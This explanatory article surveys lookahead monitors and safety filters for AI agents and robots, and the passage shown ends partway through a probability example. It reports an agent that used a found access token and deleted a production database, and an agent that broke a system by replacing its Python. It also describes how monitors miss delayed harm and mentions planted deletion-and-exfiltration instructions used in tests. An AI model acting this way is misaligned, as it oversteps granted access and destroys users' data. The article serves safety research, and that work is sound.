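# Lookahead monitors that forecast harm several steps before an agent causes it

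## What can a lookahead monitor see that a check of one action cannot?

A lookahead monitor is a separate program placed between an autonomous AI agent and its environment. Before each action runs, the monitor estimates whether the agent will cause harm some steps later. Its verdict controls a gate, which lets the action through or sends it back for revision. Many papers call such a monitor a guardrail. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as opening files, sending messages, running commands or moving a robot arm. After each action it receives an observation, such as the contents of a file or an error message. An action and the observation that follows it make up a step, and the sequence of steps in one run of a task is a trajectory.

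*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitor that uses a language model to predict consequences, assumes that the agent has no malicious aims. It attributes any harm the agent causes to the agent's own limited reasoning or to text that an attacker has planted where the agent will read it.

### What the verdict depends on

A single-action monitor checks whether the proposed action is acceptable now. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes a typical one. It receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the agent's proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Only allowed actions run. After any other label, the agent gets a short explanation and proposes a different action from the same state.

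A history-aware monitor also receives the earlier steps. For instance, *PROACT-Agent* (2026) evaluates the whole run so far, including what the environment has returned, before the agent's language model produces its next action. It does not forecast later steps.

A lookahead monitor bases its verdict on a forecast of what will happen after the proposed action. If $I$ is the instruction, $s_t$ the current state, $a_t$ the proposed action and $H_t$ the history up to step $t$, a single-action monitor computes a verdict $v(I, s_t, a_t)$ and a history-aware monitor computes $v(I, H_t, a_t)$. A lookahead monitor computes $v(I, H_t, a_t, F_t)$, where $F_t$ is the forecast. Most lookahead monitors also read some history, and the one Chen and colleagues built reads up to seven earlier steps.

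A monitor's label is a poor guide to what it does, because papers don't classify monitors along these lines. "Reactive" usually describes a monitor that checks single actions, but "proactive" is used more loosely. In their paper on *DreamGuard*, a small neural network that scores risk without describing the future in words, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply "proactive" both to monitors that use memory and to monitors that make predictions. *StepSafe* (2026) uses another classification, dividing the field into checks of a whole plan, predictions of an action's outcome, tracking of risk over the run so far, and checks of single steps.

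### A shared file and a broken Python

Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each operation is routine. When the agent proposes the link, a single-action monitor receives only a file in a workspace folder and a request to share it. The monitor could flag the request if the file still carried a visible "internal" label. Without the label, it lacks the information it needs, and better reasoning about the current screen can't supply it.

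A history-aware monitor has a record of where the file came from, so it can detect that a public link to this internal file would be a leak. The gate blocks the link before it exists, so detecting the leak at the last step is still early enough to prevent it. A lookahead monitor might have warned earlier, when the file was moved, but the earlier warning would have helped little. Moving a file is easy to undo, and many runs that begin with the same two operations end in a harmless internal summary.

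Chen and colleagues describe a different sort of case, which they observed in practice. An agent has to run a software project that needs a different version of the programming language Python from the one the system uses. The careful approach is to create a virtual environment, a separate installation that leaves the system's Python alone. The project's requirements don't include this step, so the agent changes the system's version. The project runs, but the package manager and some critical services break because they depended on the old version. One likely remedy is to reinstall the system.

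The steps before the upgrade show an agent reading requirements and hitting a version error, which if anything makes the upgrade look justified. The steps after it will show services failing, but by then the damage is done. To stop the upgrade, a monitor would have to estimate its consequences when the agent proposes it. Nothing in the trajectory shows that other programs rely on this Python installation, so the monitor has to draw on general knowledge of operating systems or check the machine. Chen and colleagues write that a reactive guardrail would likely allow the upgrade, but this is an expectation, not a test result.

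### A judge that reasons ahead unprompted

A single-action monitor might also catch delayed harm if it is a capable language model. Suppose it receives the instruction, the current state and a command that replaces the system's Python, and has to judge whether the action is acceptable. Warnings against this command are common in programming forums and manuals, and so presumably in the model's training text. The model may well reject the command because the package manager would stop working. That verdict depends on an estimate of what will happen later, so the model is acting as a lookahead monitor for this action, even though nobody gave it a forecasting component.

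In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 language models read 1,139 simulated runs turn by turn and decide at each turn whether to interrupt. In some runs, an agent sets an autoclave, a sealed steam vessel, to an unsafe temperature, and the text describes rising pressure and the sounds of expanding metal without using any word such as "explode". The larger closed models inferred that the heat would cause a pressure overload. Smaller models often missed this and named unrelated chemical hazards instead. All the models were given the earlier turns, but none had a separate module for prediction.

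Lin and colleagues' results are harder to fit into the classification. They ran several monitors on the same set of agent runs, in which risk builds up gradually. GuardAgent, which they class as reactive, uses a language model to turn safety requirements into executable checks. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 87.1% of the unsafe runs, compared with 25.8% for Chen and colleagues' SafePred, which forecasts explicitly.

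GuardAgent may have intervened earlier because it objects more often, not because it looks further ahead. It also intervened in 66.7% of the safe runs, against 44.4% for SafePred, and both false-alarm rates are high. The test set was small (the percentages are consistent with 27 safe runs), and Lin and colleagues were testing SafePred as a rival to their own system, on material it was not designed for. Still, the "reactive" label was not a reliable guide to which of the two monitors would intervene sooner in this test.

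Sun and colleagues tested whether monitors were anticipating harm or reacting to alarming words. They replaced those words in every run with neutral ones, left the events unchanged, and counted how many premature interruptions moved to the right moment. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model QwQ-32B had each stopped more than 60% of the runs too early. With neutral wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 115 of its interruptions and QwQ-32B only 27. The alarming words had triggered early stops in both models, but Gemini could more often time its interruption correctly from the events alone.

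Lookahead monitors and checks of one action differ only in degree. Even the simplest check relies on an implicit forecast, since deleting a file is bad only because the file will then be gone. An explicit forecast $F_t$ is computed from the same history and proposed action, so it adds no new observation of the run. It can add knowledge of how environments behave, drawn from training or past runs, and computation spent working out an action's consequences instead of judging how the action looks. A strong model may do some of this without an explicit forecast. Evaluations should therefore measure how much explicit forecasting improves the monitor's verdicts when the model, inputs and safety rules stay the same.

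Few comparisons hold that much fixed. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) comes close in form, testing three kinds of monitor on the same 72 recorded runs, 38 of which ended in a violation. A language model that judged each action with no memory flagged 52.6% of the violating runs and 38.2% of the safe ones. When the same model also saw the three most recent actions, it flagged 57.9% and 47.1%, so the added history increased flags on both kinds of run but hardly helped the model tell them apart. A statistical forecaster, which looks up the chance of a violation within the next few steps, flagged 94.7% of the violating runs and 11.8% of the safe ones.

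This large win for forecasting is weaker evidence than it appears, because the forecaster classified the agent's situation with the same rules that defined a violation, while the language model had to infer what would count. The forecaster was also given the type of task, which in this collection nearly determines whether a run ends in a violation. All 100 of the communication runs did, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, compared with 6 of the 157 runs in system administration and debugging. A rule that ignored the agent's actions and flagged every communication and data-handling run at the outset, and no others, would have done about as well as the forecaster, catching 97% of the violating runs in the full collection and flagging 12% of the safe ones.

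The shortage of suitable tests makes the question harder to settle. Chen and colleagues, who regard reactive and predictive monitors as complementary, point out that existing benchmarks mostly contain immediate violations and few delayed harms. Even an accurate forecast adds little on these benchmarks.

### The last preventable moment

To prevent harm, a monitor has to give its warning while the harm is still preventable. In the Python case, the harm becomes visible when a service fails to start, perhaps long after the agent has finished, but it can be prevented only before the upgrade runs. A correct warning between those two moments can at most help with the repair.

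Sun and colleagues mark two turns in every run of their benchmark. The earliest-signal turn is when the first observable sign of risk appears, and the trigger turn is when continuing would lead to irreversible harm. In one run, the signal is the environment's report that some files are tagged "critical asset", and the trigger is the agent's command to skip confirmation and delete the whole batch. An interruption is well timed if it comes at or after the signal and before the trigger.

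On average, the 16 models interrupted too late in only 0.4% of runs, but too early, before any sign of risk had appeared, in 46.6%. The best model, GPT-4o, interrupted at the right time and for the right reason in 40.7%. None of the models dates from 2026, so current ones may do better. Stopping before any sign of risk would also halt harmless work in ordinary use. The benchmark understates this problem because every run in it contains a hazard.

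How early a monitor must warn depends on the last moment at which the harm can still be prevented. Lin and colleagues define the first hazard step as the earliest step whose proposed action would cause concrete harm if it ran. Because the gate acts before the action runs, a monitor that blocks at that step is still in time. But their measure of early warning counts only interventions before that step, so a single-action monitor that blocked every harmful action just before it ran would score zero despite preventing all the harm. Early warning is useful when the decisive action does not look harmful, as with the Python upgrade, or when stopping takes time, as with a vehicle that needs room to brake.

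Dhodapkar and Pishori use "point of no return" differently, to mean a state from which an agent left alone has more than an 85% chance of committing a violation within five steps. A gate can usually still stop an agent in that state.

### Measuring a monitor on one run

Suppose the Python case takes ten steps and a monitor labels a recording of the run, so its warnings do not change what happens.

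| Step | What the agent does | Harmful action? | Monitor's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the project's instructions | No | |
| 2 | Lists the installed packages | No | |
| 3 | Starts the project, which fails | No | |
| 4 | Checks the system's Python version | No | |
| 5 | Downloads another version | No | Yes |
| 6 | Replaces the system's Python | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Installs the project's libraries | No | |
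| 8 | Starts the project, which now runs | No | Yes |
| 9 | Removes a system package that clashes with the new version | Yes | |
| 10 | Calls the package manager, which crashes | No | |

Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags. It flagged one of the two harmful actions, so its recall is 50%. Precision is the share of its warnings that are right, which here is one in three. The false alarm rate is the share of safe actions that it flags, which here is two of eight, or 25%.

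Lead time is the number of steps between the first warning and the harm. If the first warning comes at step 5 and the harm appears at step 10, the lead time is five steps. In this example, the harm can be prevented only before step 6 runs, so the warning is useful. A first warning at step 8 would still have a lead time of two steps, but it would come too late to prevent the harm. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by counting back from the first hazard step, which is step 6 here, so they count the warning at step 5 as one step early.

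A forecast's horizon is how many steps ahead it looks. A monitor judging the replacement at step 6 has to look four steps ahead to predict the crash at step 10. With a horizon of three, its forecast ends at step 9, when the project is still running well, and it can't predict the crash until step 7, one step after the replacement.

Whether the warning at step 5 is a false alarm depends on whether one counts by action or by run. Downloading a file does no harm, so the warning is a false alarm when counted by action but a timely success when counted by run. Chen and colleagues report false alarms by action, while Lin and colleagues report the share of safe runs in which the monitor intervenes at least once, and the two figures can differ greatly. On recorded web tasks, Chen and colleagues found that SafePred raised false alarms on 4.5% of safe actions. If such errors were independent, a monitor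 with that rate would interrupt about 37% of safe ten-step runs.

### A deleted database

An incident in April 2026 provides a test case for all three kinds of monitor. PocketOS, a small maker of car rental software, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, for ABC News, that the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy that customers do not use. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, but that volume held the production database. By the founder's account, the deletion took about nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that the agent had used an access token it found in an unrelated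 file. Railway later restored the data.

A single-action monitor could have caught this deletion. Nobody had asked for it, so a check of the proposed action against the instruction, like the one in *OSGuard*, could have blocked it as unrelated. A rule requiring a person to confirm every volume deletion would also have worked. A more permissive judge might have allowed the deletion by treating a volume in a test environment as expendable. A history-aware monitor would have had further evidence against the deletion, since the record showed where the token came from.

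The case for a lookahead monitor is weaker than it looks. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. In the text Gizmodo published, it also said that it had not read Railway's documentation on how volumes behave across environments. Explanations an agent generates after the event are poor evidence of what caused its action, but these show what a forecaster would have needed to know. Without that documentation, a forecaster could have made the same guess and predicted a harmless cleanup.

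Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the agent had called an old interface that lacked the company's delayed deletion, and that Railway had since changed it. Delayed deletion keeps data for a while after the delete command, so even a slow monitor, or a person reading a log, has time to prevent the loss.

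## How do control engineers work out whether harm can still be avoided?

Control engineers, who design the systems that steer aircraft, cars and robots, have long dealt with physical versions of the problem that the Python upgrade poses. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which proposes extending their methods to generative AI, they start from the difficulty that an action can appear to break no constraint and still take the system into a state from which it can't avoid catastrophe.

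Control engineers calculate whether any sequence of future actions would still keep the system safe. This calculation, called reachability analysis, is the oldest form of lookahead monitoring. It requires a model of how the system responds to each action the agent could take, but not a forecast of what the agent will do.

### States that lead to failure whatever happens next

A state $s$ describes everything about the system that affects its future, such as a car's position and speed. The failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states that count as failures, such as those where the car touches an obstacle. A margin function $\ell(s)$ measures how far a state is from failure and is negative inside the failure set.

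The unsafe set contains every state from which the system will end in failure no matter what it does. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. Once the arm yanks the bottom of the bag upward, the sweets will fall out even if the arm then slows down or turns the bag. The failure set contains only states in which sweets have already spilled, while the unsafe set also contains the states just before the spill.

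The safety value function $V$ gives the smallest margin the system will ever have if it takes the best possible actions from now on:

$$V(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. If $V(s_0)$ is negative, even the best policy ends in failure, so $s_0$ belongs to the unsafe set. When time advances in steps and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the function obeys a recursion:

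$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

The value of a state is the smaller of its present margin and the best value among the states it can reach next. Taking the smaller number means that later safety can't cancel out an earlier crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, usually adds up rewards, so a large gain can outweigh a crash.

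To solve the recursion, an engineer can start with $V = \ell$ and use the recursion to update $V$ repeatedly. After $k$ rounds, $V$ accounts for failures up to $k$ steps ahead. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that for many systems the values settle as $k$ grows. The result then covers all future time. The same calculation gives the safest action in each state, which is the one that leads to the highest next value.

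### A car that needs 33 metres to stop

A car travelling at $v = 20$ m/s (72 km/h) that can brake at $b = 6$ m/s² needs $v^2/2b = 400/12 \approx 33$ metres to stop. If the margin is the gap $d$ to a stationary obstacle ahead and the car can avoid it only by braking, the value function is $V = d - v^2/2b$.

| Gap | Value | Result of full braking from here |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | +26.7 m | Stops with 26.7 m to spare |
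| 40 m | +6.7 m | Stops with 6.7 m to spare |
| 30 m | −3.3 m | Hits the obstacle at 6 m/s |
| 2 m | −31.3 m | Hits the obstacle at 19 m/s |

A collision is already certain when the car is still 30 metres away. A monitor that looks only for contact, and predicts a tenth of a second ahead, would not warn until the gap was 2 metres, too late for braking to reduce the speed of impact much.

If the driver or the software takes one second to react, the car travels 20 metres before braking and needs 53 metres in total to stop. The recursion gives the same figure when the car can change its action only once a second. At a gap of 40 metres, one second of braking leaves the car 23 metres away at 14 m/s, with a value of +6.7 metres. One second of coasting leaves it 20 metres away at 20 m/s, with a value of −13.3 metres. Coasting for one second is safe only if the gap is at least 53 metres at the start.

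The example also shows why no fixed horizon suits every situation. To warn in time, a monitor that assumes constant speed must look 2.7 seconds ahead at 20 m/s and 3.5 seconds ahead at 30 m/s, including reaction time. The value function accounts for this automatically because speed is part of the state.

### From a value to a safety filter

A safety filter combines a monitor of this kind with a backup action. In every step:

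1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The filter uses its model to predict the state that would follow.
3. It checks that a backup manoeuvre starting from that state would avoid failure.
4. If the manoeuvre exists, the proposed action runs. Otherwise the filter overrides the agent and runs the backup.

The guarantee comes from repeating the check. The filter allows an action only if it leads to a state with a working backup. When the filter rejects an action, the system can still use the backup verified one step earlier. So if the system starts with a working backup and the model is right, it always has one.

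Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does the check by computing $V$ for every state in advance. It is named after the differential equation that replaces the recursion in continuous time. To allow for disturbances such as wind or slippery roads, engineers treat the problem as a game, which *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) describes as a zero-sum game between the controller and the disturbance. If the road might reduce the car's braking to 4 m/s², the filter uses that value and requires 50 metres instead of 33. The system may take any action until it reaches the edge of the unsafe set, where it has to take the safest one.

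This guarantee holds only for disturbances within the assumed bounds. If ice cuts braking to 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres to stop, and a filter designed for 4 m/s² would let it get too close.

Within those bounds, the method is also as permissive as a safe filter can be. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) explains that the states with non-negative value form the largest region in which a controller can keep the system safe. However, engineers usually compute $V$ on a grid of states, which grows quickly as variables are added. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) therefore replaces the exact solution with a learned approximation for vehicles.

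Predictive safety filters solve a smaller problem at every step, so they don't need the grid. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) introduced one that can be added to any reinforcement-learning algorithm. It uses model predictive control, which plans a short series of inputs, applies the first and plans again. If the filter finds a safe plan that begins with the algorithm's proposed input, it lets that input through. Otherwise, it modifies the input. The filter uses a model of the system built from data, and its plan allows for model errors that vary with the state and the input.

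The guarantee covers all future steps, but Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in a follow-up, *Predictive control barrier functions*, that small deviations from the model's assumptions can make the filter fail. For example, a disturbance might push the system into a state from which the planner finds no safe plan. They add a relaxed version of the planning problem that always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works.

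Model predictive shielding is simpler still, because the designer supplies the backup policy, such as braking to a halt, and the shield doesn't have to search for one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019), the shield simulates the learned policy's next action followed by the backup at each step, and it switches to the backup if the simulated run is unsafe. This works for known, deterministic dynamics. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) points out that nobody can guarantee safety in general when there are random disturbances, so a shield can at most make failure unlikely.

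When a safety filter relies on a fixed backup, a warning means that the backup will soon be unable to prevent harm, even if another action still could. With 30 metres to go and an empty lane alongside, the car might still swerve. A shield whose only backup is braking would have taken over before this point, while a full reachability calculation that included steering might not. How often a filter interferes therefore depends on the quality of its backup as well as its forecasts. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares several such methods by the states in which each does not override the controller.

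### When nobody can write the equations

Unlike braking, sweets sliding out of a soft bag do not follow a simple formula, so Nakamura and colleagues learned both the dynamics and the failure set from camera images. Their world model is a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state $z$, and predicts how the environment will change after an action. A second network learns to classify latent states as failures or not from images labelled by people or a simulator. Reinforcement learning then approximates the value function from the world model's predictions, without further risk to the robot.

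For this they used a slightly altered recursion:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(\hat z')\Big\}$$

Here $\hat z'$ is the predicted next latent state. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is just below 1, ensures that repeated updates converge to a single solution. It also gives distant failures slightly less weight than the exact recursion does.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to steer around one obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. The image-based monitor scored 0.984 on F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with 0.987 for a learned monitor with access to the true state. In tests from 250 starting states where the car could still avoid the obstacle, the image-based safety policy succeeded in 240, and the policy with access to the true state succeeded in 246.

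They then simulated an arm that had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded run, the blocks had fallen by step 28, but the value function turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. This warning came before the fall but too late to prevent it, since a negative value means no action will help. The filter therefore evaluates the predicted next state before the action runs and intervenes while the value is still slightly positive, which leaves room for errors. Over 50 runs, it reduced failures from 36% to 20% and raised successful lifts from 64% to 80%.

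In a test with a real robot arm and a bag of Skittles, researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recorded attempts, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. A deliberately poor controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills lost only one sweet each. A good controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs whether or not the filter was on, so the filter did not visibly interfere with it. The samples are small, but the difference for the poor controller is large.

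The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, neither of which appeared in its training data. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder encoded the new bags as similar objects, but the world model had never learned how they move. They offer no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the failure classifier and the value function can combine.

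Such a filter can be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained without data on cars entering a certain forbidden area. In the model's prediction of a drive into that area, the car jumped to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions rates the drive as safe.

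Their remedy is to count unfamiliar predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state, measure how much the networks disagree, and add every transition with too much disagreement to the failure set. They use held-out data to set the threshold so that the filter rarely mistakes a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one.

In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, the robot failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter overrode about 38% of actions, up from 7% with the original, and left 8% of attempts unfinished, up from 1%, but the success rate still rose from 68% to 72%. The statistical guarantee covers only how reliably the filter recognizes familiar transitions, and Seo and colleagues caution that predictions can still be wrong for those transitions.

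*When World Models Lie* (2026) instead adjusts the filter's caution during operation. It compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation, and assumes larger errors after poor predictions. Neither remedy restores information the encoder has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that if a safe and an unsafe situation produce the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, calls latent filters indispensable as empirical safeguards but notes that they lack strict analytic guarantees.

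Unlike a filter, some predictors of robot failure don't compute a backup action, so they may give an accurate warning when the robot has no safe action left.

### Steering and shopping with a language model

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the same calculation to agents built on language models. They argue that most guardrails only refuse, and that refusing can itself cause harm, as when an agent declines to steer a moving car. Their system, ReGuard, learns a monitor and a recovery policy together.

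ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, that reads a text description of the situation. Pandya and colleagues trained it with double deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each possible action. They treated every token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. After each completed action, a simulator supplied the margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. In the finished system, a negative value means the proposed action is unsafe, and the action with the highest value is the recovery. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card for driving and 150 hours for shopping.

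In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two obstacles, and the agent can only steer left, right or straight on. Pandya and colleagues first let each system do all the steering. The figures below are shares of runs, and they don't add up to 100% because a few runs ended in neither outcome.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
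| Recovery policy trained to copy it | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Recovery policy trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the policy that had the true state, but the comparison with general-purpose models is out of date. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and the comparison included no models released in 2026. ReGuard was also trained on this course, while the general-purpose models were given only instructions.

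As a monitor, ReGuard almost never raised a false alarm, rejecting about 1% of the actions from which the best recovery policy could still have saved the car. But it flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed. Pandya and colleagues explain that it overestimates its ability to recover. GPT-5 judged almost every action unsafe, whether or not it was.

In another experiment, more directly relevant to the value of looking ahead, Pandya and colleagues placed guardrails around three driving agents. They compared ReGuard with an equivalent of Llama Guard, a safety classifier for language models, which they trained on labels that recorded only whether the very next state was a failure. When this classifier stopped the simulation at each warning, it had the lowest failure rate, but no more cars reached the goal than without a guardrail. A real moving car also can't be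 stopped instantly the way a simulation can.

They then gave the classifier a recovery policy to use instead of stopping. This policy had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered throughout, but success still did not improve substantially. The classifier triggered it only when a crash was one step away, too late for even a good policy to do much. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents, although its own recovery policy was slightly weaker. This is good evidence that the timing of the warning made the difference, at least on a simple course where the car can't stop.

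In the shopping test, the agent has to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. One cart held seven items worth $469.89. The unprotected agent, Llama-3.1-8B, removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47, in that order. Before the third removal, it could still have finished with the two cheapest items for $31.46. After it, the cheapest remaining pair cost $50.99, so the agent could no longer meet the budget. Removing the cheapest item lowered the value function, which is the best achievable margin, from +$18.54 to −$0.99. The change wasn't visible on the page, since the cart was far over budget before and after. The agent ended at $118.98, while ReGuard finished the same cart at $40.94.

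Overall, ReGuard met the budget for seven of eight carts, but so did GPT-4o with no special training. The untrained version of ReGuard's model did so for five. A test of eight carts is too small to compare these systems reliably, but the tie suggests that a capable general model may already plan well enough for simple purchases.

In the third test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, played by another language model. Advice at dangerous moments reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the simulated driver followed only advice that sounded urgent, and otherwise did the opposite, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard's instructions contained the correct steering direction, so it had to word the advice but not work out the manoeuvre.

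### Can anyone write down a software agent's failures?

Unlike a car, which has a few controls and an obvious way to fail, a software agent can type any command, and there is no natural way to list how a command can cause harm. *SiLR* (2026), which proposes a different safety check for tool-using agents, objects that shielding methods assume a fixed set of actions and need either a backup policy or a model of the dynamics.

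Pandya and colleagues keep the search over actions manageable by limiting which tokens the model can choose. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, but at each point they allow only the smallest set that together holds 90% of the original model's probability. This also keeps the output readable, but it means ReGuard can't find a recovery to which the original model assigns very low probability. That limitation may matter most in unusual emergencies.

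They argue that designers should define the failure set by outcomes, not by the agent's words. For example, a rule that the user's bank balance must stay above the monthly cost of living covers every purchase, however the agent phrases it. For harms without such a number, they suggest written rules, constitutions for AI systems, or other models as judges. They describe how to specify safety for AI systems as an open research problem. They acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and that each trained guardrail enforces one fixed specification.

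This answer is convincing for budgets and collisions but much less so for the Python upgrade. To train a guardrail against that harm, a designer would need a simulated computer on which other programs depend on the installed version, and a margin that drops when those programs break. A designer who foresaw the breakage could simply forbid the upgrade. Changing the specification later is a smaller problem because *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) already trains robot filters that take the safety constraint as a sentence, so a new constraint need not require a new filter.

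*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) gives a more modest answer that suits software better. An engineer describes the agent's situation with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether it has permission to write in a protected folder, and sorts its possible tool calls into types. The backup is to halt and hand over to a person. Halting would be dangerous in a moving car but is safe in many software tasks.

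The method fits a Markov chain to logs of past runs to estimate how each type of call changes the facts. It then calculates the highest probability of irreversible harm that any agent could cause with the permitted calls, and forbids calls until that probability falls below a chosen limit. Because the calculation covers any agent, the limit still holds when a company replaces the language model. Where the logs contain too little data on a call, the method uses the worst outcome the engineer has listed for it.

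Baheri and Wei tested a shield built from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did anything harmful. They applied it to that agent and to six configurations of small Qwen2.5 models in a simulated file system, where about a quarter of the runs contained a planted instruction to delete production logs and email them out. None of the 1,050 runs with the shield ended in harm. Without it, up to 84.7% of a configuration's runs ended in harm.

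The shield affected useful work differently in two of the models. The 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in 55.3% of its runs with or without the shield, which blocked only the planted deletions. The 3-billion-parameter model tended to change a folder's permissions before obtaining confirmation. That call is harmless by itself but makes an unauthorised write possible. When the shield blocked it, the model often went back to get confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%.

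The guarantee depends on the engineer's facts and on the list of each call's possible outcomes. Baheri and Wei offer a statistical test that can reveal missing facts but can't prove that none are missing. They also state that leaving out a possible outcome breaks the guarantee. For example, an engineer who made the same wrong guess as the PocketOS agent would have left the loss of the production database off the list.

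## How can the chance of future harm be calculated from past runs?

Baheri and Wei's limit holds for any agent, so it has to allow for behaviour that a given agent may never show. Recorded runs can also show what one agent tends to do. If a household agent has often switched on a stove and walked out of the kitchen, a monitor can use those runs to estimate how likely harm is the next time it does so. This calculation estimates how likely the agent is to avoid harm in practice, whereas reachability analysis determines whether it still can.

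ProbGuard is a monitor of this type. Its developers released it in 2025 as Pro2Guard and revised it for ASE 2026, a software engineering conference. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safety rules, classes ProbGuard as the only probabilistic monitor among the 38 studies it reviews. The survey also mentions AgentGuard, a related system outside those 38 that keeps learning its model while the agent runs.

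### From recorded runs to a table of probabilities

An engineer starts with a safety rule, such as that the agent must not stay out of the kitchen longer than a set time while the stove is on. This rule depends on three true-or-false facts: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. ProbGuard records only these facts at each moment of a run and ignores details such as what is in the pan. Each combination of true and false values is an abstract state. The engineer also writes code that excludes impossible states and impossible moves between states. For household agents, the translation took about 200 lines of Python.

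Before deployment, the agent performs the task many times, and ProbGuard counts how often it moves from each abstract state to each other state. In the developers' example, the runs contain 184 moves out of the state "in the kitchen, stove off", and 31 of them lead to "in the kitchen, stove on", so the estimated probability of that move is 31/184, or about 17%. A full table of these probabilities defines a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

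Plain counting goes wrong when the recordings contain no example of something that can happen. Suppose the agent left the kitchen nine times with the stove on and always came back in time. Staying away too long would then get a probability of zero, and every forecast would treat a fire as impossible. ProbGuard avoids this by adding one imaginary observation to every possible move, a technique called Laplace smoothing:

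$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ is the total number of moves out of $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of states that can follow $i$. With two possible moves, staying away too long now gets a probability of $1/11$, or 9%. Nine observations are too few to rule out a risk of that size.

ProbGuard uses the finished chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current state. It intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold $\theta$, so a higher threshold makes it stricter. ProbGuard can either halt the agent or add an alert to the agent's prompt that identifies the rule, the current state and the risky move. The alert never overrides the agent's choice. Because ProbGuard can calculate the probabilities in advance, each check during a run takes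 only milliseconds.

### A stove worked by hand

Suppose an agent has just switched on a stove. From the kitchen, it has a 0.7 probability of finishing cooking safely and a 0.3 probability of leaving with the stove on. Once away, it has a 0.6 probability of returning to the kitchen and a 0.4 probability of staying away too long. The run ends when the agent finishes cooking or stays away too long.

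Let $h_K$ be the chance of eventual harm when the agent is in the kitchen and $h_A$ the chance when it is away. Each is an average over what can happen next:

$$h_K = 0.7 \times 0 + 0.3\,h_A \qquad\qquad h_A = 0.6\,h_K + 0.4 \times 1$$

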